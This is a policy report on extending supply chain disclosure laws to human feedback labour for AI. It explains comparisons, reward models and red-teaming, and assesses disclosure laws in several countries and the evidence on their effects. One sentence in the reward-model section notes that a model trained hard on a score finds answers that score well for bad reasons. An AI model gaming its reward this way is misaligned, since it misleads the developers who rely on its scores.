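# Supply chain disclosure law as a model for transparency about human feedback labour

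## Human feedback work and disclosure laws

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments about a model's output, which developers use to train or test the model. People may choose the better of two answers, rate an answer on a scale, correct it, or decide whether a passage is dangerous. Many of them work for outsourcing firms or staffing agencies, or for themselves through an online platform, rather than for the companies whose models they shape. Outsiders can learn little about who these workers are or the terms they work under.

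Other industries faced this difficulty earlier. *AI and Human Rights*, a post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, draws the comparison with garments, minerals and manufacturing. From 2010 onwards, several legislatures responded to abuse in such industries with disclosure laws, which require large companies only to report what they do about forced labour and similar abuse in their supply chains. Companies publish this report, called a statement, once a year in most countries. Extending this duty to human feedback is meant to improve both the workers' conditions and the judgments that models depend on.

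### What data workers do

A data worker is a person whom a company pays to label, rate, write or moderate data for AI, whether as an employee, an agency worker or a freelancer. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It can then continue a page fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Data workers supply much of what the model needs to learn to do both.

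Workers write example answers, which developers train models to imitate. A worker receives or invents a prompt and writes the reply an ideal assistant would give, following guidelines that can run to dozens of pages. A careful generalist can do this for everyday requests, but companies recruit people with degrees and years of practice for subjects such as tax law or organic chemistry. An example answer is not strictly feedback, because the worker has no AI output to judge, but the same people often produce both under the same contracts.

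Workers also compare answers. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. One answer is long and warm and assures the user that an occasional tablet does no harm. The other is three lines long and correctly warns of bleeding. A worker who doesn't already know which answer is right has to look it up, which takes time.

A rubric splits such a judgment into separate points, such as whether the answer names the interaction, sends the user to a doctor or pharmacist, and avoids inventing a dosage. The worker marks each point as met or missed. In a newer arrangement, experts write the rubric and a model does the marking. Each human judgment then has more influence, because the model may use one rubric to grade thousands of answers.

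Some workers label harmful text by sorting it into categories such as threats, sexual abuse or instructions for weapons. Developers use the labels to clean training data and build filters. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025), a law review article, cites press reports that OpenAI used low-wage workers in Kenya to process violent text for ChatGPT. Other workers do what the industry calls red-teaming. They try to provoke a model into giving dangerous or false answers and record what worked, so that the developer can train the model to resist those attempts and check the next version.

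Johnston adopts a scheme that divides the software side of the AI supply chain into eight stages. People make decisions about classification and weighting during dataset collection, training and fine-tuning. Human feedback drives alignment, the stage in which the developer adjusts the model to improve its output. Alignment often begins before release and continues after it, so a developer keeps buying feedback work for as long as it maintains the model.

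Some feedback comes from models that developers use to grade other models. Where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, developers may need neither a person nor a model to judge it. Human judgment still matters where no such check exists, and developers test their automatic graders against it. The term "oversight data" covers all the human feedback developers rely on to steer, evaluate or monitor a model.

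### How comparisons train a reward model

A training run can produce millions of answers, too many for people to read. Developers therefore use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a second model whose only function is to score answers.

The developer first collects a large set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the worker preferred. The reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered to produce a single score instead of text. It scores each answer together with the prompt. If the preferred answer already scores higher by a clear margin, training changes little. If the other answer scores higher, training adjusts the reward model to shrink and eventually reverse the gap, with larger adjustments for wider gaps. The worker's choice supplies only an order, not absolute scores, so training searches for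 scores that fit as many of these orderings as possible. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

Developers then train the main model further. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, because a model trained hard enough to raise its score will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Some methods drop the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons, so they still depend on the comparisons just as much.

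Workers' errors reach the model in the same way. If workers in a hurry tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and the main model will become wordy for every user. A habit that most workers share does not cancel out over many comparisons the way scattered mistakes partly do. A record of the choice alone does not show whether the worker knew the subject, or had four minutes or forty seconds for the task. The terms of the work could therefore matter even to someone who cares only about the model.

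### From developer to worker

There is usually at least one other company between an AI developer and the person who picks an answer. Vendors, such as the American companies Scale AI and Surge AI, supply data work to developers. Some vendors run offices where staff work in shifts. Others run platforms that freelancers log in to from home, or use a subcontractor, such as a local staffing agency, to hire the workers. Partnership on AI lists full-time staff, contractors, subcontractors and gig workers, spread over offices and homes, and concludes that this variety makes it hard to map who is doing what and where.

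Each party in the supply chain has different information. The developer knows what the data is for, what price it pays and how often workers agree with one another, but it may not know how much of that price reaches the worker unless the contract requires the vendor to report it. A vendor with its own staff knows their pay and turnover, but where a subcontractor does the hiring, the vendor may see little more than an invoice and an accuracy figure. The subcontractor or platform holds the contracts, log-in times and complaints. The worker knows how long a task really takes, but may not know how the answers will be used or who the client is, since vendors can hide a client behind a project name.

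Relevant knowledge is also dispersed within a developer. Partnership on AI describes decisions that affect data workers as scattered across several teams and functions. A research team might set a task's difficulty and deadline, for instance, while a purchasing department negotiates the price, and neither sees how many hours people work as a result. A developer required to describe the labour conditions behind its feedback would first have to gather facts that nobody in the supply chain now has in full.

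### Four disclosure laws

Modern disclosure laws begin with the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, which the California Legislature passed as *SB-657 Human trafficking* (2010). The act took effect in January 2012 and covers retail sellers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide gross receipts above $100 million a year. A company counts as a retailer or manufacturer based on the main business code on its state tax return, so a company with any other code is exempt even if it also sells goods. The duty to disclose covers the direct supply chain for tangible goods.

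A covered company must disclose "to what extent, if any" it does five things:

- verifies its product supply chains for risks of slavery and trafficking;
- audits its suppliers;
- requires direct suppliers to certify that their materials comply with the relevant laws on slavery and trafficking;
- keeps internal standards and procedures for employees or contractors who fall short of company rules;
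- trains the staff and managers responsible for the supply chain.

Two of the five usefully require a company to disclose weaknesses in its checks. It must say if no third party carried out the verification and if its audits were not independent and unannounced. The California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explain that, because of the words "if any", a company that makes no effort must post that fact under each heading, and that doing so meets the duty. The disclosure goes on the company's own website, behind a conspicuous link on the homepage. The statute does not specify who must approve or sign the disclosure, set a yearly deadline for renewing it or create a public register.

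The United Kingdom's version, section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015*, is wider. It covers suppliers of services as well as goods, and any of a company's supply chains. The threshold is a yearly turnover of £36 million, according to the Home Office's guide for businesses, *Transparency in supply chains* (2025). Companies incorporated abroad are covered if they carry on part of their business in the UK. For each financial year, a company must set out the steps it has taken to keep slavery and trafficking out of its business and supply chains, or state that it has taken none. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must publish it on its website with a prominent homepage link. Uploading it to the government's central registry is voluntary.

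Section 54 of the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* requires a statement only to set out the steps the organisation has taken or to admit that it has taken none, as the official explanatory notes confirm. It lists six topics that a statement "may" include: the organisation's structure and supply chains; its policies; its due diligence processes; where the risks lie and how it manages them; how effective its measures are, by whatever indicators it considers appropriate; and staff training. The Home Office guide adds some non-binding detail. It counts the services that support a business and the route by which workers come to their jobs as part of the supply chain, and it divides its suggestions into a basic and an advanced level. At the basic level, a company explains what it does not know, for example because it has not mapped suppliers below the first tier. The advanced level includes how suppliers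 recruit workers and through which agents or brokers, and many of the facts about a subcontracted data worker would fall under it.

Parliament is now considering stricter rules. According to the law firm Linklaters in *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting* (2026), the Immigration and Asylum Bill would make the suggested topics mandatory and require whoever signs the statement to confirm that, as far as they know, its contents are correct. On several topics, a company could still choose to make the disclosure, assert that the risk does not exist, or admit that it has taken no action and give reasons. The bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

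Australia made the content of statements compulsory from the start. Its *Modern Slavery Act 2018* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018) applies to entities that are based or operate in Australia and have consolidated revenue above A$100 million a year; smaller ones may report voluntarily. Under section 16, every statement must identify the reporting entity and describe its structure, operations and supply chains. It must also describe the risks of modern slavery in those operations and supply chains, the actions the entity has taken to assess and address them, including due diligence and remedies for victims, and how the entity judges whether those actions work. Finally, it must explain how the entity consulted the companies it owns or controls and include any other relevant information. The entity's governing body approves the statement, and one of its members signs it. The government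 then publishes it on an online register, where readers can find and compare statements in one place.

Canada's Fighting Against Forced Labour and Child Labour in Supply Chains Act came into force on 1 January 2024 and binds certain government institutions as well as companies, as the law firm Torys (2026) notes. It covers companies that are listed on a Canadian stock exchange, or that have business or assets in Canada and meet two of three size tests: C$20 million in assets, C$40 million in revenue, and an average of 250 employees. In either case, the duty applies only to companies that deal in goods, directly or through a company they control. They must report the steps they took in the previous year to prevent and reduce the risk of forced and child labour, along with their structure and supply chains, policies, risks, remedies, training and ways of assessing effectiveness. Unlike the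 other three laws, the Act also requires them to report measures to make up for income that vulnerable families lose because of the company's own efforts against abuse, as when a supplier sends home a child whose wages supported a household. A member of the governing body must sign a statement that the board has approved the report. The company posts the report on its website and files it with the government, which keeps a public catalogue.

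The British, Australian and Canadian laws overlap a good deal. Bora, Arodi and colleagues (2025) compared the texts in *AIMSCheck*, a study of software for checking statements, and found nine elements common to all three, including approval and signature, although most are only suggestions in the British law. They put the expected number of statements at about 12,000 a year in the UK, 6,000 in Canada and 3,000 in Australia. Neither these three laws nor California's require a company to report wages, working hours, the number of workers at a supplier or a supplier's name. Companies report on their own efforts, and readers have to infer workers' conditions from those reports.

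### Due diligence laws and import bans

A due diligence law, such as France's Duty of Vigilance Law or Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, requires a company to look for, prevent and remedy abuse in its supply chain, and usually to report on it. An import ban applies to the goods themselves rather than to the company's reporting. *Bill C-35* (2026), which is before Canada's House of Commons, would prohibit importing goods produced by forced labour.

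After more than ten years' experience of disclosure rules, the British government now intends to move beyond them. *Responsible Business Conduct* (Reynolds, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the business secretary, reported that an official review had found the existing framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". The government plans a due diligence law, covering services as well as goods, for businesses with a turnover above £350 million, but has set no date for it. The threshold is nearly ten times that of section 54, so companies between the two figures would still have only a duty to disclose.

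### Two questions for the evidence

The case for using supply chain disclosure law as a model for human feedback depends on whether a duty to disclose improves conditions for the workers at the far end of the chain, and whether it improves oversight data. Evidence can at least partly settle both questions.

Existing supply chain disclosure laws were meant to improve conditions for workers, and they have been in force long enough for researchers to measure results. They were not meant to improve the product, so they offer no precedent for using disclosure to improve feedback data. Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act, for example, was not passed to raise the quality of goods. Partnership on AI argues that unfair treatment of data workers undermines the quality and safety of AI systems, but its post includes no measurements. A vendor might raise pay and still allow workers only forty seconds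 for a question about warfarin. Data might also improve without any rise in pay, if a developer published who judged its data and how, and then responded to outside criticism. Studies of companies under disclosure laws can therefore show only whether disclosure improves working conditions. Finding out whether the data would improve requires experiments that change the terms of the work and measure the resulting judgments.

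## How disclosure is meant to change company conduct

A company can comply with a disclosure law without changing its conduct. A minimum wage law sets what an employer must pay, and a pollution tax sets a charge per tonne, but under a disclosure law any pressure to change has to come from people who read what the company publishes, and the company decides how to respond. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this an ambiguous signal. Drawing on eight American disclosure systems, they describe an "action cycle" that must be completed before such a signal has any benefit: a rule produces new information, users take it in and act on it, and the company notices their actions and responds. Supply chains add a step, because the reporting company is often not the employer.

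### From a legal duty to a workplace

Suppose a developer buys comparisons of AI answers from a vendor, which hires workers through a subcontractor. The workers have forty seconds for each comparison and earn nothing for work that the vendor rejects. For a disclosure law to change this, it must apply to the developer, and the developer must publish a statement that covers these conditions. Somebody must read the statement, understand it and put pressure on the developer. The developer must then change what it buys or the terms it buys on, and the subcontractor must change the work.

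A disclosure duty produces a useful statement if the company expects to lose more by ignoring the law than by obeying it, and if the law requires it to disclose the relevant facts. None of the four existing laws would require the developer to mention the forty seconds.

People must then read the statement. Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information when it serves a goal they already have, fits the way they make decisions and makes sense to them. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Under a scheme adopted in 1997, restaurants display an inspector's A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they choose where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. State rules on disclosing medical errors have achieved much less, partly because patients choose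 a hospital on the advice of doctors, family and friends. A supply chain statement on a corporate website is more like these medical error disclosures than the restaurant grades.

Readers who understand the statement must also care about it and have some means of acting on it. According to Fung and colleagues, labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions in the ones they had. Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion. In *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, Maciá (2023) examined an American rule that requires listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products may have financed armed conflict in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies that reported a higher risk had higher revenues and share returns than those that reported a lower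 risk. Maciá suggests that consumers and investors may take an unflattering report as a sign that the company is honest or focused on profit.

Pressure changes purchasing only if managers notice it, know what it is about and can act on it. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales when shoppers want less sugar. In an AI company, a complaint about deadlines might reach the press office but not the team that sets the deadlines. Some companies, though, act before anyone has complained. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases appeared. This is the most hopeful finding for supply chain statements, because a company that fears embarrassment may change its conduct even if hardly anyone reads what it files.

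The last step lies outside the developer's direct control. The developer may pay more per comparison, and the vendor may keep the difference. The developer may also drop the vendor, which improves its next disclosure statement but leaves the workers without jobs. Fung and colleagues would say that the law then had effects without being effective, because people changed what they did but not in a way that served the law's purpose. Whether a change reaches the workplace probably depends on somebody being close enough to check. *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2025) found that publishing named factories' results improved compliance in garment factories under the International Labour Organization's Better Work programme. Both media scrutiny of the suppliers and the factories' own management systems strengthened the effect, while transparency by the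 brands that bought from them made no significant difference. A disclosure law puts its duty on the developer, which is the equivalent of those brands.

### When silence counts against a company

Some economists argue that much of disclosure law is unnecessary because companies with good practices will disclose voluntarily and the rest will then have to follow. They call this process unravelling.

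In a hypothetical market, five vendors' working conditions rank from 1, the worst, to 5. Buyers know the range but cannot tell which vendor is which. If all five stay silent, buyers treat each as a 3, the average. This undervalues the vendors ranked 4 and 5, so they publish proof of their rank. Buyers then treat each of the three silent vendors as a 2, which gives number 3 a reason to publish. The remaining two average 1.5, so number 2 publishes as well. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer that it ranks 1.

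*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, traces the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. If the result held in practice, a legal duty to disclose would add cost but no information. But it rests on strong assumptions: disclosure costs nothing, and buyers can verify it, will pay for better quality, and assume the worst of a seller that discloses nothing.

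Each of these assumptions is doubtful for labour conditions. If buyers cannot check a claim of fair pay, the worst vendor can make the same claim as the best, so honest disclosure brings no advantage. If buyers do not care how a vendor treats its workers, vendor number 5 has no reason to publish. Companies across an industry may also prefer to stay silent. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for them all. An AI developer with better labour practices than its rivals might stay silent for a similar reason.

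Even when disclosure is truthful and costs nothing, people underestimate how bad withheld information is. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose to reveal or withhold it, but could not lie. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a high guess and the second for an accurate one, so in theory everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did so, but most players with a 2 hid it. They earned more by hiding it because the guessers assumed that hidden numbers were higher than they were. Over 45 rounds, play settled into the predicted pattern only in the version where players learned the true number after every round. People who buy access to a model hardly ever learn afterwards what the data workers earned, so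 they lack the feedback that corrected players' guesses in the laboratory.

A legal duty to disclose can fix some of this. California and Britain require a company that has done nothing to say so, which is harder to misread than silence, which readers judge too kindly. However, a duty does not make claims checkable or make readers care about them, and it can discourage companies from investigating. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that when information is costly to gather, sellers who must disclose whatever they find may choose to find out less. A developer that must report everything it knows about its subcontractors' pay therefore has a reason not to ask about it. A law would need to require companies to investigate as well as report, or at least to disclose what they have not investigated.

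### Targeted transparency and its critics

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are the best-known defenders of disclosure as a policy tool, but they attach many conditions. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) use the term "targeted transparency" for rules that make companies or agencies publish standardised facts for a specific purpose, as opposed to a general right to know. They advise governments to look for another tool when nobody agrees on how to measure the problem, when the risk is hard to communicate, or when no agency has the capacity to oversee the system. They think a ban may be better where any remaining hazard would be unacceptable, as with mercury in food. By that reasoning, disclosure suits matters of degree, such as pay rates and time limits, better than it suits forced labour, which the existing laws mainly address.

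Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think mandated disclosure is itself a flawed technique. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions. In their view, it can succeed only through "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must interpret the duty and assemble the data, and busy readers must find, understand and weigh the result. They also argue that disclosure does harm by driving out better regulation, since legislators who have passed a disclosure law can feel they have dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what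 kind would help.

*Defending Disclosure*, a reply published in The Regulatory Review, as that essay was, accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching and ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The restaurant grades are an obvious example. But the dispute applies only partly to supply chains, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise standard disclosures meant to help people choose wisely for themselves, such as a borrower comparing mortgages. Someone who reads a supply chain statement is concerned with another person's welfare. This weakens the motive to read, but it also means that the reader need not be an ordinary consumer. A union researcher, a journalist or a pension fund analyst can read two hundred statements and publish a ranking that takes a minute to read.

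Both camps accept that disclosure demands a lot of its audience, and much of their disagreement is about whether intermediaries can read and interpret the reports for others. Weil and colleagues think intermediaries often can, but warn that these groups may have aims of their own. Maciá offers some support for this view, finding that among companies whose mineral reports a non-profit scored, those with good scores had higher revenues in later quarters. A law on human feedback would do better to serve intermediaries from the start by requiring comparable figures in a fixed format rather than prose for the public.

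### Three gaps in AI data transparency

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, apply this older research to rules that make AI developers describe their training data. They identify three gaps, and a law can close one without closing the others. The specification gap is between a law's purpose and the information it requires, the enforcement gap is between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks or punishes, and the outcome gap is between compliance and the change in conduct that lawmakers wanted.

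To examine the specification gap, they list possible aims of data transparency and the minimum a developer would have to disclose for each. Two of the aims concern data workers: letting people choose AI services whose makers paid fairly, and checking that nobody used forced or child labour. Both require details of who labelled and collected the data and how the developer or vendor paid or credited them. They write that consumers currently cannot confirm that a company paid its data workers fairly. For forced and child labour, their best suggestion for verification is a complaint system through which regulators could censure companies that leave abuses out of their reports.

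Pay disclosures are hard to check because a model retains no trace of what workers earned. Researchers can sometimes show that a developer trained on a particular book by getting the model to reproduce passages from it. But a worker who prefers the shorter answer about warfarin adds the same record to the training data whether the job pays two dollars an hour or twenty, so questioning the finished model cannot reveal the wage. Shen and colleagues conclude that even the push to check a report may have to come from workers, vendors or others who know it is wrong. A law that required pay figures would therefore be of little use without payroll audits or protection for workers who contradict the company.

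Advocates often describe AI disclosures as nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues take the comparison more literally than most. Two federal agencies with scientists on staff oversee American food labels, but the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. In random samples from 1994, it found that the labels on 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and both agencies later stopped random sampling. Consumers have no federal right to sue over a false claim, although a competitor harmed by one does. Enforcement has been this limited even though any laboratory can test food. Wage claims would be harder to check, because a regulator would have to start with the payroll of a subcontractor, quite possibly abroad.

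Food labels also illustrate the outcome gap. After sesame became an allergen that companies must declare, more products listed it, because over-reporting carries less risk of a penalty than omission. A developer could similarly declare that labour risks may exist at every vendor it uses. That statement would be safe and probably true, but it wouldn't help anyone compare vendors. Customers who object to a developer's practices also need a better alternative, which they won't have if all the leading developers buy feedback on similar terms.

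### What a chain of partial successes adds up to

Losses at each step build up quickly, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a disclosure law covers 1,000 companies and 80% of them, or 800, file a statement. If 30% of those statements address the point at issue, such as the terms on which subcontractors hire, 240 remain. If readers act on half of these, 120 companies come under pressure. If 40% of those companies change their conduct, the law has changed what 48 companies do, or 4.8% of the original 1,000, even though no single rate is very low.

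The next table shows how that 4.8% would change if one link improved and the rest stayed the same.

| Link | Assumed rate | Result if the rate rises by 10 points | Result if the link never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files a statement | 80% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Statement addresses the point | 30% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Statement finds a reader who acts | 50% | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Pressure changes conduct | 40% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

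Because the rates multiply, improving the weakest link, which here is content, would raise the result most. Getting every company to file would raise the result only to 6%, while getting every statement to address the point would more than triple the current figure. Content is also the link that a legislature can change most directly, by setting mandatory criteria, the matters that every statement must address.

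The links do affect one another, though. If mandatory criteria doubled the share of statements that address the point to 60%, but companies met them with stock phrases and readers acted on only a quarter of those statements, the result would be 4.8% again. The calculation also covers only changes in company conduct, and if only half of those changes got past the vendor to the workers, the figure would fall to 2.4%. The effect could also be larger than calculated, because companies that act in anticipation don't need a reader to act first, and because the 48 companies could account for far more than a twentieth of the workers if they included the largest buyers of data work.

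### A separate route to better oversight data

Disclosure might improve the feedback itself, even if customers had no sympathy for workers. A developer could publish, for each large set of comparisons, how long people had for each judgment, what they knew about the subject, how often a second person agreed and how much of the work anyone rechecked. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions could then favour one whose medical feedback came from pharmacists with time to look things up. Auditors could use the same facts to decide where to look for faults, and researchers could compare them with different models' errors. If careful feedback attracted customers, other developers would have a reason to buy it.

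The unravelling argument is more likely to hold here than it is for wages, because a bad answer would hurt the hospital, which gives it a reason to care. Part of the claim is also easier to check. An auditor could ask qualified people to judge a random sample of the comparisons again, then count the disagreements. But the auditor would need access to the data, and Shen and colleagues find that fully validating the quality of training data often requires more access than any existing policy mandates. They add that developers can correct for some flaws during training, for instance by giving more weight to under-represented views, so a poor dataset does not always produce a poor model.

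The effect of disclosure also depends on whether the published facts predict good judgments. Companies tend to improve whatever figure they have to publish. Dranove and Jin describe hospital report cards that encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have hurt their scores. A vendor that had to publish how often its workers agree could avoid difficult questions, on which careful people differ. It could also dismiss workers who often disagree with their colleagues, including the one who disagreed because they had looked up warfarin.

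## Which laws already cover human feedback work

A supply chain disclosure law covers human feedback work only if it applies to a company that buys or sells human feedback and counts data workers as part of that company's supply chain. Johnston examined several supply chain laws and found that they apply to some AI developers but leave out many others. Since then, the European Union has narrowed its law and Germany has begun to dismantle its own. Johnston also names the British, Australian and Canadian laws but does not test whether they extend to services such as human feedback.

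The laws that most plainly apply to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cover only slavery and similar abuse. Broader laws on working conditions probably do not bind either company yet.

### Laws written for goods

Johnston argues that California's act is limited to tangible goods and so leaves out companies that sell only AI services, because in ordinary usage retailers sell goods and manufacturers make them. California already had hundreds of technology service companies in 2010, yet neither the act nor the documents around it mention services, so the legislature probably left services out on purpose.

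The act may not apply to Google and Microsoft, although Johnston thinks it does because they also make physical products. Coverage depends on the business code on a company's tax return, so a company that files as a software business has no duty under the act, no matter how many laptops it sells. A company that files as a manufacturer would report on its laptops but could leave out the people who rated its chatbot's answers.

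A laptop with a built-in AI assistant is a harder case, since human feedback helped to make something that a shop sells. But a freelancer's opinion of two answers, bought through a vendor and a subcontractor, is hardly part of a direct supply chain. Johnston suggests that campaigners could ask a court to read the law more broadly, so that a seller of goods that uses AI to manage its supply chain or draft its sales contracts would have to include the AI supplier in its disclosures. This seems unlikely to succeed, because a court that agreed would find it hard to exclude any other office software.

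Canada's act has much the same limit. It does not cover a developer that sells only subscriptions. A developer that also sells devices may have to report, but only on forced and child labour in producing those devices.

Import bans also apply to goods. The American ban covers "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", which Johnston reads as physical objects. From 14 December 2027, the EU's Forced Labour Regulation will ban products made even partly with forced labour, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Investigators may request employment contracts, payroll records and transcripts of interviews with workers. No disclosure law requires companies to publish such direct evidence of data workers' conditions. But the European Commission's guidance also lists shipping documents and isotopic tests, which trace where a material came from. An online chatbot has no shipping documents and no material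 to test, and it is doubtful that the ban could ever apply to one.

### Britain and Australia

The British and Australian laws do cover services, and OpenAI far exceeds their revenue thresholds. Johnston reports that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025, more than a hundred times the threshold in either country. A company must also do business in the country to be covered. A developer that employs staff and sells subscriptions in Britain almost certainly carries on part of its business there, and the same reasoning applies in Australia. A large vendor with customers in either country would have its own duty to report. A vendor that works only for American clients would not, but its workers would still be part of the supply chain of any client that reports.

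Under section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act, an office in Nairobi where people label violent text for a developer is part of that developer's supply chain, just as a cotton farm is part of a clothing retailer's. But every topic in the required statement is optional, so a developer can lawfully write about its laptops and office cleaners and leave out the labellers.

Australia's act is the most useful of the four disclosure laws here because it is not restricted to goods and requires companies to address every topic it lists. A developer that spent heavily on data work and never mentioned it would have trouble defending its statement as a description of its supply chains. However, the act only addresses modern slavery, which does not include the situation of a freelancer who earns two dollars an hour and can log off at any time. The act's definition does include deceptive recruiting,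 which could apply where a recruiter hides from applicants that the job consists of reading descriptions of violence, but it does not cover low pay or a forty-second time limit.

### Germany and Norway

The German and Norwegian due diligence laws cover a wider subject but have a narrower reach. Germany's act applies to "all products and services" of a company and to every step needed to provide them, at home or abroad. If a developer trains its chatbot on people's comparisons, making those comparisons is surely such a step. The company must regularly analyse risks, set up a complaints procedure and deal with risks at indirect suppliers, where many data workers are.

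But the act applies only to companies with a head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees in the country. By Johnston's figures, Google had more than 2,500 employees there and Microsoft about 3,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic had fewer than 1,000. Counting employees also suits this industry badly, because a platform that pays tens of thousands of freelancers but employs only a few hundred people would presumably stay below the threshold.

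A German government bill would also abolish the annual report, the part of the country's supply chain law that most resembles a disclosure law, and leave only a duty to document compliance in its place (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*). The due diligence duties would stay, according to *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act* by DIHK, the German chambers of commerce. The authorities switched off the online form for filing reports on 7 November 2025, before parliament had voted on the bill (Taylor Wessing, *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change*, 2026). Parliament debated the bill in January 2026 but had still not voted on it by August (ZDFheute, *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*).

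The governing coalition decided in July to adopt the EU's weaker rules unchanged, which would leave about 150 companies under the law, according to *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026). This plan may face a legal challenge, because the EU directive contains a clause meant to stop countries from using it to weaken existing laws. Koch (2026) reported in *Lieferkettengesetz* that the government was still working on the change in early December.

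Norway's Transparency Act, in force since 2022, has far lower thresholds. A company must meet two of three: 70 million kroner in sales, 35 million kroner in assets, and 50 full-time employees. A foreign company must also offer goods or services in Norway and be liable to tax under Norwegian law. Johnston takes this to require a fixed place of business, such as an office, and concludes that the act covers Google and Microsoft but did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic at the time of writing. On this reading, either company could come under the act by opening an office in Norway.

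A company covered by the act must carry out due diligence, publish an account of it every year and answer written requests for information from anyone. The act's full title refers to "decent working conditions", so people can ask about pay and time limits. A journalist could ask Microsoft how it deals with the risk of underpayment at the vendors that rate its models' answers. No other law discussed here requires companies to answer such requests from outsiders.

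Johnston would replace tests of physical presence with tests of market presence, and suggests that $10 million in revenue or 100,000 users in a country should be enough for the law to cover a company. This is the better measure for AI developers, because they can serve a whole country without having an office there.

### The EU directive after the cuts

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which member states must write into national law, comes closest to that measure. It covers a company's upstream business partners, including their part in "the provision of services" and in developing a service. Johnston argues from this wording that an AI developer must examine the software side of its supply chain as well as its chips and data centres. The argument is sound, because a vendor whose workers rank answers is helping to develop the service.

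When Johnston wrote, the directive applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €450 million in EU turnover. Omnibus I, an amending law in force since 18 March 2026, raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion for EU companies, and to €1.5 billion in EU turnover for foreign ones, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The EU has also postponed the directive twice, so member states now have until 26 July 2028 to pass their own laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to the law firm Eubelius. The duty to publish an annual statement has a separate timetable, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

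OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both be covered by the time the duty starts in July 2029, but outsiders don't have the figures to confirm this. OpenAI, for one, does not publish its revenue by region. The new threshold of €1.5 billion in EU revenue is about $1.7 billion at $1.15 to the euro. On its mid-2025 revenue, OpenAI would have needed to earn about 17% of its income in the EU to meet it, compared with about 5% under the old threshold. However, the test uses the financial year before last, which for a duty starting in July 2029 is roughly 2027. Anthropic's revenue projection for 2027, which Johnston cites, was up to $34.5 billion, and 5% of that from the EU would be enough.

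Adopting the EU rules unchanged, as Germany plans, would exempt most of the companies that the German act now covers. But it could bring in two developers that the act misses, because foreign companies would be assessed by their EU turnover instead of their number of employees in Germany.

Few vendors are likely to reach the €1.5 billion threshold, so the directive would cover data workers mainly as part of a developer's supply chain, where the amended version makes them easier to overlook. When harms in several areas are equally likely or equally severe, a company may prioritise those involving its direct business partners, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. A developer could therefore examine a vendor's own offices before the agency that hires the vendor's home workers.

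The same amendments cut back the EU's sustainability reporting rules, which are closer to a disclosure law because they require companies to report on their own operations and their suppliers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits the general reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. A supplier with 1,000 employees or fewer may refuse to give information beyond what a voluntary standard covers, and the reporting company may use estimates instead. A platform with many freelancers and few employees could presumably refuse too. Companies may also leave out trade secrets. However, the European Commission must revise the reporting standards to favour figures over narrative, which would make reports easier to compare if any of the figures concerned data workers.

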